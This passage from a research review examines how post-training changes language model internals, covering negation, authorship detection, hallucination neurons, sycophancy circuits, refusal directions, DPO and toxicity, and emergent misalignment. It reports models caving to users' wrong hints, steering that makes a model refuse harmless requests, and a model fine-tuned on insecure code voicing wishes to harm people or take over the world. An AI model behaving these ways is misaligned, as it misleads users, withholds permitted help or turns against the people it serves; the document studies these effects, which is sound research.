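On 100 pairs, the OLMo 2 base model scored 0.34 and the SFT model 3.09. Copying the states of the statement's own words after layer 12 raised the base model to 2.59, which is 2.25/2.75, or 82% of the repair. He repeated this at 12 depths in four models:

| Model | Number of layers | Largest share carried by the statement's own states | Layer by which states after the statement carried at least 96% |
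|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 82%, at layer 12 | 16 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 32 | 23%, at layer 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 19%, at layer 11 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 45%, at layer 12 | 20 |

The only text after the statement was an instruction to answer in one word and the cue "Answer:". By about the middle of each network, the states at these positions contained the whole difference between the checkpoints. In earlier layers, the statement's own states also contributed. In Gemma 3 12B, the states of the instruction and question *before* the statement accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16.

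The statement's contribution in OLMo 2 survived when the question came last, with 75% at layer 12. In that order, the model processes the statement before any instruction to judge it, so SFT must have changed how OLMo 2 encodes negated sentences in general. In Gemma 3 4B, the post-trained statement states were necessary for the repair but not sufficient. Copying them into the base model barely helped, but replacing them with the base model's states in the post-trained model almost abolished the repair.

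These results don't fit a pure change of readout, in which the statement's states would be interchangeable. They also don't prove that SFT added a new feature, because Laubrock exchanged complete states, which can't distinguish a new feature from an old signal that training let through. States copied from the later positions also contain everything accumulated there in lower layers, so the patches show where the difference was at a given depth but not which computation produced it.

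### When post-training makes a judgement worse

Post-training had the opposite effect when the question was who wrote a text. Laubrock asked the same six pairs of models whether a human or an AI had written German texts: 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. Probes separated the two classes well, with median d′ values of 1.35, 2.66 and 3.70. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well, so the information was largely ordinary vocabulary and style.

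The models' answers made little use of it, and post-training lowered their sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. The mean change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries. Across three wordings of the prompt, including the original, the mean change was −0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline under all three.

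A user would often not notice the decline. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the order of its preferences changed while its answer stayed nearly constant.

A negative d′ is also harder to interpret here than for the negated statements. When Laubrock trained probes in the Gemma models on the newspaper segments and applied them to the chats, the probes scored about −0.46, because some properties that mark AI text in a newspaper mark human text in a chat. A model with one fixed rule could therefore be right about one kind of text and wrong about the other. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI, but in these chats the human messages contained more of them. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing, but he can't test this with his data.

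In the two models he traced on the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 and Apertus, the decline came with SFT, and the later stages added little. Stitching pointed to the early layers rather than the middle ones. The stitching results were less clear than for negation, since an Apertus hybrid whose bottom 8 layers came from the SFT model scored −0.50, below both the base model (0.43) and the SFT model (−0.04). In patching, copying the text's states had no effect from layer 14 onward, where the positions after the text carried the difference. Below layer 14, the text's states carried a substantial part of the difference in Apertus and none in OLMo 2. So in Apertus, training again changed how the model encodes the text as well as how it uses it.

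Laubrock is the only author of this work. Outsiders can't rerun the authorship tests because the German texts are confidential, unpublished or under copyright. The negated statements are public, and he provides a script that repeats the main analyses.

### Two thousand labelled examples

One explanation for the opposite effects is that SFT teaches a model to read a question correctly only if the training data contain examples of that kind of question. Laubrock searched the data for OLMo 2 and Apertus and found that each had more than 2,000 requests to judge whether a statement was true (the figure for Apertus is an estimate from a sample). He found no requests to judge whether an AI had written a text.

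He then tested the idea by training. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model under five conditions, with three runs of each, always on the same 20,000 conversations. In four of the five conditions, he added about 2,000 judgements of German news texts, which differed only in the question or the labels. One set had correct labels, one labelled the more formal texts as AI-written, one had random labels, and one asked about the topic of the text instead. These are the d′ values of the answers, averaged over the three runs:

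| Test texts | No judgements | Correct labels | Formal = AI | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news sources | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on news and textbooks but made them worse than chance on the chats. This would be expected if the model had learned to use the cues that mark AI text in the news, and Laubrock tested that explanation text by text. He fitted a probe for AI-written news on the base model and applied it to the chats. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels. Classifiers that used only words or letter sequences from the same news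 predicted the same answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43. For models trained without authorship labels or with random ones, the probe's correlation was between −0.12 and 0.04.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning changed the readout. Probes worked as well after fine-tuning as before, and probes trained on either the base or the fine-tuned model transferred to the other with almost no loss at the positions of the text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples seems to have connected the answer to features that pretraining had already built, even on texts where those features indicated the wrong answer.

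It doesn't explain the decline after the developers' own fine-tuning. Training on the 20,000 conversations alone left the answers close to the base model's, although the conversations came from the same data that OLMo 2's developers had used. Laubrock trained small added weights on about 2% of that data, so the decline may be due to a longer run or a particular part of the data.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, draw a related distinction between what a model represents and what it can report. According to Laubrock, they identified a small subspace of the internal states whose contents a model can put into words, and post-training shapes those contents. A probe could then find information that the model can't report because it lies outside this subspace. Post-training could also change a model's answers by letting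 a signal into the subspace or keeping it out, without giving the model a new way to represent what is true.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

Truthfulness might still depend on a few specialised units. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six instruction-tuned models for neurons linked to hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers. They asked trivia questions ten times each and kept 1,000 that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. At the words that stated the answer, they measured each neuron's contribution,

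contribution = ‖what the neuron adds‖ / ‖total output of the feed-forward block‖.

They trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that forced it to rely on few neurons. The neurons it counted towards a wrong answer made up 0.001% to 0.035% of all neurons.

On new trivia answers, the classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, their accuracy ranged from 72% to 97% in five models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was right 43% of the time, compared with 51% for the random neurons.

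Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. With higher factors, the models generally accepted more false premises, misleading passages and harmful requests, and more often abandoned a right answer when challenged. These behaviors didn't increase steadily in every model. The team concludes that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply rather than false facts, and notes that strong amplification may push the network outside its normal range.

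Two kinds of evidence suggest that these neurons originated in pretraining. First, the classifiers from the tuned models, applied to the base models without retraining, ranked wrong answers above right ones more often than chance in all six models. In the Mistral models, the AUC on trivia exceeded 0.86. Second, instruction tuning changed the weights of these neurons less than average. In a ranking of all neurons where 1 means the least change and an average neuron is at 0.5, the selected neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, the paper reports only that the averages were above 0.58, so the neurons there may have changed just a little less than most.

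The transfer to base models is better evidence that the correlation existed before post-training than that the neurons' function did. The questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure things than those it always gets right, so a neuron that responds to unfamiliar names would predict errors in both the base and tuned models without causing them in either. Gao and colleagues tested the neurons' effect on compliance only in the tuned models, so post-training could have left the neurons alone and changed what later layers do with their output.

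It is also unclear whether these neurons form a stable group. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues showed their classifier carries over to other datasets, but did not directly measure how much the sets of neurons overlap. When a penalty favours using few neurons, the classifier can keep only one of several that carry the same signal, so a search on different questions might return a different list.

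## Giving in to a user's wrong hint

Language models often abandon a right answer after a user suggests a wrong one. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The usual explanation is preference training, because raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse when biased preference data strengthen sycophancy, but not what changes inside the network.

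In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin tracked the attention heads behind this behaviour across training stages. They asked separately whether post-training creates these heads, makes them active in conversation, or strengthens their effect.

### Four hints and two measures

The test consists of multiple-choice questions, and each hint points to a wrong option, say B. The hint may be a statement from the user ("I think the answer is B"), a fake earlier answer by the model, an irrelevant fact about option B, or a worked example that gives B as the answer to the same question.

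*Caving* is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, out of those it answers correctly without the hint. *Susceptibility* also captures smaller shifts:

susceptibility = P(B with the hint) − P(B without the hint).

If a user's hint raises the probability of a wrong answer, B, from 5% to 35%, susceptibility is 0.30, even if the model still answers correctly. Post-trained models gave in to wrong hints 4% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the hint.

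To find the heads involved, the team patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the end of the prompt with its output on the same question without the hint. They then counted how many switched answers became correct again. They call a head a *reader* if it attends most often to the hinted letter, and a *writer* if patching it restores many answers but it usually attends to something else.

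There is little evidence that readers pick up the hint and writers pass it on, as their names suggest. The team tested this path only in Gemma 2 2B, where patching three readers restored 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the team held the writers' outputs fixed. Patching three random heads from the same layers restored 10, or 3 with the writers fixed, so the writers also pass on signals from other heads. And a reader may attend to the letter B only because the model is about to choose it.

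### The same few heads for every hint

In four post-trained models, the team ranked heads by how many answers each restored when patched alone. They then patched the top-ranked heads together and tested them on more switched answers, drawn from all four kinds of hint. In Llama, they had also used a fifth of these answers to select the heads.

| Model | Answers restored by 8 heads | By 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
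| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 44% | 58% |

Random sets of eight heads restored at most 8% of the switched answers in the first three models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread over many more heads. Heads selected using three kinds of hint also restored 60% to 98% of the answers that the fourth kind had switched, in the two models where the team tried this.

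These results are evidence against a separate mechanism for each hint, but the shared heads may not be specific to hints. Every hint leads the model to choose a wrong letter, and the patch inserts outputs from a run in which the model chose the right one. Patching heads that only select an answer would therefore restore the right letter whatever the hint.

The circuit also mattered much less for open trivia questions. Patching it restored 15.6% of switched answers in Gemma 2 2B, versus 1.3% to 7.1% for random sets of heads. In Llama it restored 4 of 56, one more than the best random set.

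### Copying the old weights back

Gupta and colleagues tested whether post-training had built hint-following into these heads by copying the base model's query and output weights for three reader heads and three writer heads into the tuned model. Query weights determine what a head looks for in the text, and output weights determine what it adds to the internal state. If post-training had created the behaviour by changing these weights, restoring the old ones should remove it.

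The copy barely changed how often the models gave the hinted answer. On a fixed set of questions where a post-trained model had given in to the wrong hint, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B gave the hinted answer 80% of the time before the copy and 81% to 82% after it. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

Copying these heads from the base model into the tuned model shows that their weights don't account for the difference between the two models. But the heads may not have followed hints in the base model. The copied heads still receive input from the tuned model's other layers, where post-training could have built a new signal that the heads pass on.

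By contrast, copying the first 12 layers of the SFT model into the Llama base model raised the share of hinted answers from 21% to 90% and accuracy without hints from 3% to 72%. The important changes were evidently in layers below the readers and writers. Similarly, the first 12 SFT layers were enough to repair negation in Apertus.

An experiment that left all the base model's weights unchanged provides better evidence that the circuit came from pretraining. The team placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, which made the Llama base model give in to the wrong hints in chat format. Patching the same six heads restored 53% of the answers the model had switched, almost entirely through the writer heads, while patching random sets of heads restored at most 7%.

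### Why chat format misleads

A model can cave only on a question that it first answers correctly. In chat format, four of the six base models rarely did so, which left just 31 to 51 questions for comparing each with its tuned version. The team therefore also tested both versions in plain text. These are the caving rates in percent:

| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
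|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, the base versions of Llama and both Gemma models almost never give in to a wrong hint, so post-training seems to create the behavior. In plain text, the same base models give in on 70% to 75% of questions, and post-training lowers the rate, though not significantly in Gemma 2 2B. Only OLMo 2 gives in more often after post-training in plain text, and that increase is not significant when scoring uses written answers instead of letter probabilities.

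People don't normally prompt an assistant in plain text, so these rates don't measure its everyday behaviour. But they show that most of the base models already followed hints readily.

### Two hundred ordinary examples

The team next fine-tuned the Llama base model on 200 general assistant examples that contained no hints. After 50 training steps, the model gave the hinted answer on 86% to 94% of the fixed set, depending on the sample of examples. The full SFT model, trained on thousands of times as many examples, did so on 80%. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code produced rates of 81% to 91%.

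The eight heads found in Meta's instruct model also accounted for much of the answer switching in the models trained on general examples. Patching them restored 54% to 73% of the switched answers, while patching random heads restored at most 3%.

This training also taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions in chat format at all, so it may not have changed anything specific to hints. Accuracy without a hint was 48% to 54%. A simpler explanation is that the training let the model use its existing way of answering questions in conversation, and that this already included following hints.

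Markers that show who is speaking seem to make the base model more likely to give in. On 41 test items that it answered correctly with or without these markers, the model gave in on 46% after eight dialogue turns, but on none when the same text had no speaker roles. The team hadn't planned this comparison, and the items came from only 11 distinct questions. On a larger set, the dialogue turns raised susceptibility from 0.06 to just 0.14, compared with 0.47 in the SFT model, so context alone produced only a small part of training's effect.

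### Stronger after reinforcement learning

RLVR, the final stage of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 pipelines, rewards correct answers. Yet susceptibility to wrong hints rose in 12 of 13 comparisons between the DPO checkpoint and the final model, and 11 of the rises remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The rises ranged from 0.009 to 0.116. The 13 comparisons come from five pairs of models, so they aren't independent.

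The exception was Tülu 3 70B, whose susceptibility didn't change. Reinforcement learning had changed its weights 45 times less than those of the 8B version, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that size.

Gupta and colleagues then swapped attention patterns, which specify how much each head draws on each earlier position, between the DPO and final checkpoints of each model, Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They swapped only the patterns in the six layers just below the lowest reader and left the rest of the network unchanged. For suggested answers, the swap closed 72% and 73% of the gap in susceptibility between checkpoints in the two directions for Tülu, and 61% and 62% for OLMo. Much of the increase therefore came from a change in where these middle layers drew their information.

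This route existed before post-training. When the team increased these layers' attention to the hint from none to four times the normal level in the Llama base model, susceptibility rose from 0.05 to 0.23.

The team set pass-or-fail rules in advance and reports 13 that it didn't meet. One of these required the middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set. In Tülu, random sets of layers that included layer 17, which contains the main writer, moved 63% to 74%. New random sets that excluded layer 17, the middle layers and the reader layers all moved less than 30%, but the team noticed the role of layer 17 only after seeing the first results.

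Swapping layer 17 alone moved 64% to 68%, and swapping it together with the middle layers moved 88% to 89%. The effects of layer 17 and the middle layers overlap, probably because the middle layers influence where layer 17 attends.

Under another rule, scaling attention to the hint to match the other checkpoint's level had to move susceptibility at least 60% of the way to that checkpoint's in all four cases. In one case, it moved only 51% of the way. When the team scaled attention at the reader heads alone, Tülu's susceptibility didn't move towards the other checkpoint's, and OLMo's moved only a little over a third of the way. The reader heads therefore don't explain most of the strengthening, even though they were defined partly by their attention to the hinted letter.

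### Heads that carry a user's opinion

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes heads that carry a user's opinion from heads that help select an answer. In one prompt, the user states a wrong opinion. Another prompt has no opinion but swaps the letters of the right and wrong options, so the correct letter changes. A head that matters in both cases helps select the answer, while one that matters only in the first carries the opinion.

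In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the opinion begins to have an effect around layer 12, and the model selects its answer from layer 17 onwards. Three of the six Llama heads that Gupta's team patched, including the main writer, are in these later layers, which supports the suspicion that part of the shared circuit only selects answers. The opinion heads also carried over better to open trivia questions, where 8 of the top 10 were the same.

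Chen and colleagues found 7 of the tuned model's top 10 opinion heads and 9 of its top 10 answer heads in the base model too. The answer heads' average effect barely changed with tuning, but the effect of the ten strongest opinion heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. That probably exaggerates the growth, because those ten were chosen for their strength in the tuned model. A line fitted through all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a smaller increase.

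The base model's prompt also contained the statement "The answer is (B)" instead of a user's opinion. Training to predict text would reward relying on such a statement. Gupta's team found that it is hard to separate the model's use of wrong hints from its use of right ones. Cutting attention to the hint to a tenth of its original level in Gemma 2 2B removed 75% of the caving that wrong hints added and 76% of the accuracy that right hints added. The tuned model may therefore inherit a general tendency to use information in the prompt, not a mechanism for pleasing people.

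Pushback that names no answer, such as "Are you sure?", works partly through heads other than the opinion heads. Only 4 of its top 10 heads were also opinion heads, and several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) likewise found heads in Gemma 3 that focus on the user's disagreement and the model's own apology.

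Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, searched for heads whose output differs between right and wrong user opinions, then for heads whose output differs between true and false statements. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the top heads were the same in both searches. Silencing the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but left factual accuracy at about 70%, so these heads evidently help the model resist a user's wrong opinion. This result fits Chen and colleagues' argument that Pandey's comparison finds heads related to truth rather than heads that carry the user's opinion.

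Pandey also found the overlap in an untuned 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, where 7 of the top 15 heads were shared. Between the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.3, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. This suggests that later post-training reduced sycophancy without removing the error signal, although similar counts don't prove that the same heads persisted.

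### How much preference training adds

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the usual explanation on the stage checkpoints of three open models. They measured how often a model drops a right answer when challenged, echoes a user's opinion, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. These are their sycophancy scores, in percent, for the two models that also went through RLVR:

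| Behaviour | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Drops a right answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Echoes an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

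Across all three models, preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The SFT checkpoints already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained models. In the table, the score rose after DPO in five of six cases, which is consistent with Gupta's finding that the last stage strengthens hint-following.

This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these models. Preference training could still contribute indirectly, since developers often take SFT examples from other assistants that have already had it.

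Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 lines of models through 741 checkpoints. They gave each model a short moral account, wrote its first verdict for it, and compared how often it switched after an opposing opinion and after a neutral remark. In most lines, the models already yielded before post-training, and the later stages could make them yield more or less.

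The tendency doesn't always come from ordinary text. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra switching rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of the start of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix. In Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning.

Post-training had a clearer effect on *which* accounts made a model yield. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern in the final Tülu 3 8B, after allowing for how each model responded without pressure. Predicting from its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while predicting from a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. In the models they compared this way, predicting from the base removed at most 15%. Two assistants can therefore inherit the same tendency to yield but give in on different questions.

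## Refusal and moral judgement

Refusal is a better candidate than sycophancy for something post-training adds, because most base models already yield to users and ordinary text contains few replies like "I can't help with that request". Arditi and colleagues (2024) tied refusal in chat models to a single direction in the models' internal states, so researchers can check whether the base model already has that direction.

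### A direction that changes with training

Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction much as they had for truth, by subtracting its average state on 128 harmless requests from its average on 128 harmful ones. They then added a direction to a model's states while it processed 100 other harmless requests, and counted the answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". These are the percentages of harmless requests refused:

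| Tuned model | Nothing added | Its own direction | Its base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | 3 | 68 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT only | 1 | 100 | 85 |

In the first three models, the base model's refusal direction caused far fewer refusals than the tuned model's. In Llama, the base direction also had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both tuned models. The truth direction transferred between the same Llama models with almost no loss, so post-training seems to have changed the refusal direction much more than the truth direction.

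The SFT version of Llama is an exception. The base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, compared with 59% for the base model itself. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT leaves a model prone to refuse and that the DPO stage of Instruct's training reduced this tendency. But the SFT model comes from the Tülu 3 project, and Meta trained Instruct separately from the same base model, so Instruct's DPO stage did not start from this SFT model.

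The SFT model's direction made Instruct refuse 98% of harmless requests, even though the two models were trained separately. Either both models learned the same direction from similar training examples, or both developed it from something in their shared base model.

Some of the difference between base and tuned directions may come from the method. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. If a base model separates harmful from harmless requests less strongly, its direction is shorter and has less effect, even if it points the right way. For Llama, they also took the base direction four tokens from the end of the prompt and the Instruct direction at the last token, and used different chat templates for the two. The Gemma and Qwen directions came from the same layer and position in both versions but still transferred poorly.

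Subtracting the two averages also mixes the recognition of a harmful request with the decision to refuse it. Suppose these lie along perpendicular directions, recognition is equally strong in both models, and refusal contributes in proportion to how often a model refuses. The Llama base model refused 21% of harmful requests and Instruct refused 98%. Under these assumptions, the cosine similarity between their directions could fall no lower than about 0.76, so mixing alone is unlikely to explain the very low similarity in Llama.

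### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of them and the chat models 90%, while both refused about 3% of harmless requests. Post-training evidently made refusal more common but didn't introduce it.

Two of the three pairs were the same Gemma and Qwen models that Du and colleagues later used. Kissane and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about them, that chat training reinforces an existing mechanism. They added the chat model's direction to the base model at an adjustable strength. With a direction from either the chat or the base version, the base models refused more than 88% of harmful requests.

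The two results are compatible. The base model's later layers respond to the tuned direction, while the tuned model's later layers respond only weakly to the base direction, at least when that direction keeps its original length. Training could have produced this pattern by strengthening a mechanism the base model already had and rotating its direction, but steering alone can't confirm that it did.

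Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were trained after ChatGPT's release, so their pretraining text may have contained refusals written by chatbots. To check this, Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Steering with the base model's direction often produced what the team calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or can't help. The team concludes that chat training may have changed the mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the other two models, though LLaMA 1 is also less capable.

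In the comments on the post, a team member reports testing Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public. The model refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, although many of these refusals were again of the incompetent kind. One commenter points out that assistants in ordinary text often decline harmful instructions, and another says a base model would probably predict that a "henchman" would be less scrupulous. On this account, refusal begins as a prediction about how a certain kind of character would respond.

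### Preference training and toxic text

Preference training can also suppress unwanted text without teaching a model to refuse. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 medium, a base model with 355 million weights. Each MLP neuron adds

σ(k · x) · v

to the internal state. Here x is the state that enters the block, k is the pattern that activates the neuron, v is the direction it adds, and σ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs. The team trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then found neurons whose v pointed in the probe's direction. Many of these neurons promoted swear words or insults.

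They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. On prompts designed to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet k and v hardly changed in the toxic neurons, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original values.

DPO changed x, the state that the toxic neurons receive as input. If k · x falls from 2 to −0.5, for example, a neuron nearly stops contributing even though its own weights are the same. The shift in x came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on these prompts, but GPT-2 gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output instead of zero, so a small change in its v still has a small effect in the opposite direction. Together these effects kept x away from the patterns that activate the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues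 conclude that DPO bypassed the toxic neurons without removing them.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this accounts for only a small part of the effect. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. They then returned to each original model and set selected neurons to their average activity after DPO. These are the toxicity scores:

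| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Reducing the activation of the toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and as little as 2.5% in Gemma. The rest came from small shifts across all MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons pushed the model's internal state less towards toxicity than before, and the others pushed it more. The net reduction in toxicity was therefore the difference between a large total decrease and a large total increase.

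The four groups in the last column contain all the neurons that helped reduce toxicity. Some had promoted toxic text and became less active, while others worked against it and became more active. Yang and colleagues split each kind in two by whether a neuron's activity was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's effect. These figures are less impressive given that the groups make up about half of all MLP neurons and the team selected them for having moved in the right direction. The patch could outdo DPO because it left out the neurons that moved the other way.

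These experiments favour the view that post-training reuses what pretraining built, but they don't show that DPO switched on a ready-made circuit. They also don't support the idea of a compact safety module, because DPO's changes were widespread. Both teams trained base models directly on one narrow goal, so an assistant that learned to refuse during full post-training may work differently.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used DPO to train models that carry out tasks with tools, where safety means not taking harmful actions. Safety training largely survived later training for helpfulness. Across all the training runs, the results fell roughly along one line, with safer models being less helpful (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once only produced another point on that line, although the data included strategies that were both safe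 and helpful. A separate module for recognising danger might have let the models improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. The single line seems to fit a general level of caution better, but the study measured only behaviour, which can't establish the mechanism.

### Refusing without judging

Refusing a request is different from judging it morally, so a new mechanism for refusal would not be a module for ethics. A model can judge a massacre to be wrong and still describe it for a history student, and a keyword filter can refuse requests without any grasp of morality. Du and colleagues made Llama Instruct refuse every harmless request by adding one direction to its activations, so refusal doesn't require anything objectionable in the request. Their measure also counts an answer as a refusal if it opens with certain words, even when the model is only saying that it lacks the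 ability to do the task.

If post-training created an ethics module, disabling it should damage moral judgement on every subject but little else, and the base model should have no equivalent. Han and colleagues grouped moral judgement with other social reasoning and didn't test for such a module.

If moral judgement is a module sealed off from other skills, training a model to write bad code, with no mention of morality, should change how it codes but not how it behaves elsewhere.

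### From insecure code to general malice

Experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment contradict this prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises the main results. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to respond to simple coding requests with insecure code. In unrelated conversations, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Training on wrong answers to medical questions can also lead to harmful behaviour in other contexts.

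In a variation called inoculation prompting, researchers train on the same insecure code but change the user's message to ask for it. The resulting model doesn't become broadly misaligned. The misalignment therefore depends on what writing the code implies about the writer, not just on the code itself. A programmer who slips in insecure code unasked may be malicious, but one who supplies it on request is following instructions.

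The same kind of spread occurs without any moral content. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A shared representation of who is speaking explains both cases, because it covers the speaker's century as well as the speaker's morals. Damage to an ethics module wouldn't explain the change in the model trained on bird names.

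Wang and colleagues (2025) used a sparse dictionary method to look for such a representation inside GPT-4o. According to Marks and colleagues, several features became more active in the misaligned versions of the model. Wang's team calls the feature with the most control over misalignment the "toxic persona" feature. It is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and steering with it increased or suppressed the misaligned behaviour. Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found directions for traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, and both training and prompts could shift a model along them.

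A defender of modules could reasonably reply that ethics might be a central part that every other skill draws on, rather than a sealed one. If training on insecure code weakened or reversed that part, the model's conduct would get worse everywhere, as Betley and colleagues observed. The bird-name result would then show only that the effects of other kinds of training can also spread through the network. The toxic persona feature might belong to the central part, since changing it affects conduct in many settings.

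This version of the module claim is harder to rule out, but it is much weaker than the original. Post-training probably didn't create a feature that represents villains in pretraining text, although the feature's activity on such text in a finished model doesn't prove when it formed. The feature also seems to represent a type of person more than a rule about right and wrong. A direct test would suppress it and check whether the model's judgements of other people's acts change, and whether its own conduct does. If only its conduct changed, the feature would control which character the model plays, and the model's knowledge of morality would lie elsewhere.

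### Selecting a character

The persona selection model turns this interpretation into a general account of AI assistants. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a base model has to represent the beliefs, goals and habits of the people in them. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. The researchers compare the language model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They credit the idea to several earlier writers and say they only named it and collected the evidence.

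The account gives a rule for predicting the effects of training. For each example with input x and answer y, one asks, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

In its strictest version, fine-tuning works like updating probabilities on evidence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model considers three possible characters for the Assistant and then trains on one example of insecure code. Each character's new probability is proportional to its old one multiplied by its chance of writing that code:

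| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the code unasked | Probability after | Chance of writing it on request | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and competent | 98% | 0.1% | 11% | 90% | 98% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 33% | 90% | 1% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 56% | 90% | 1% |

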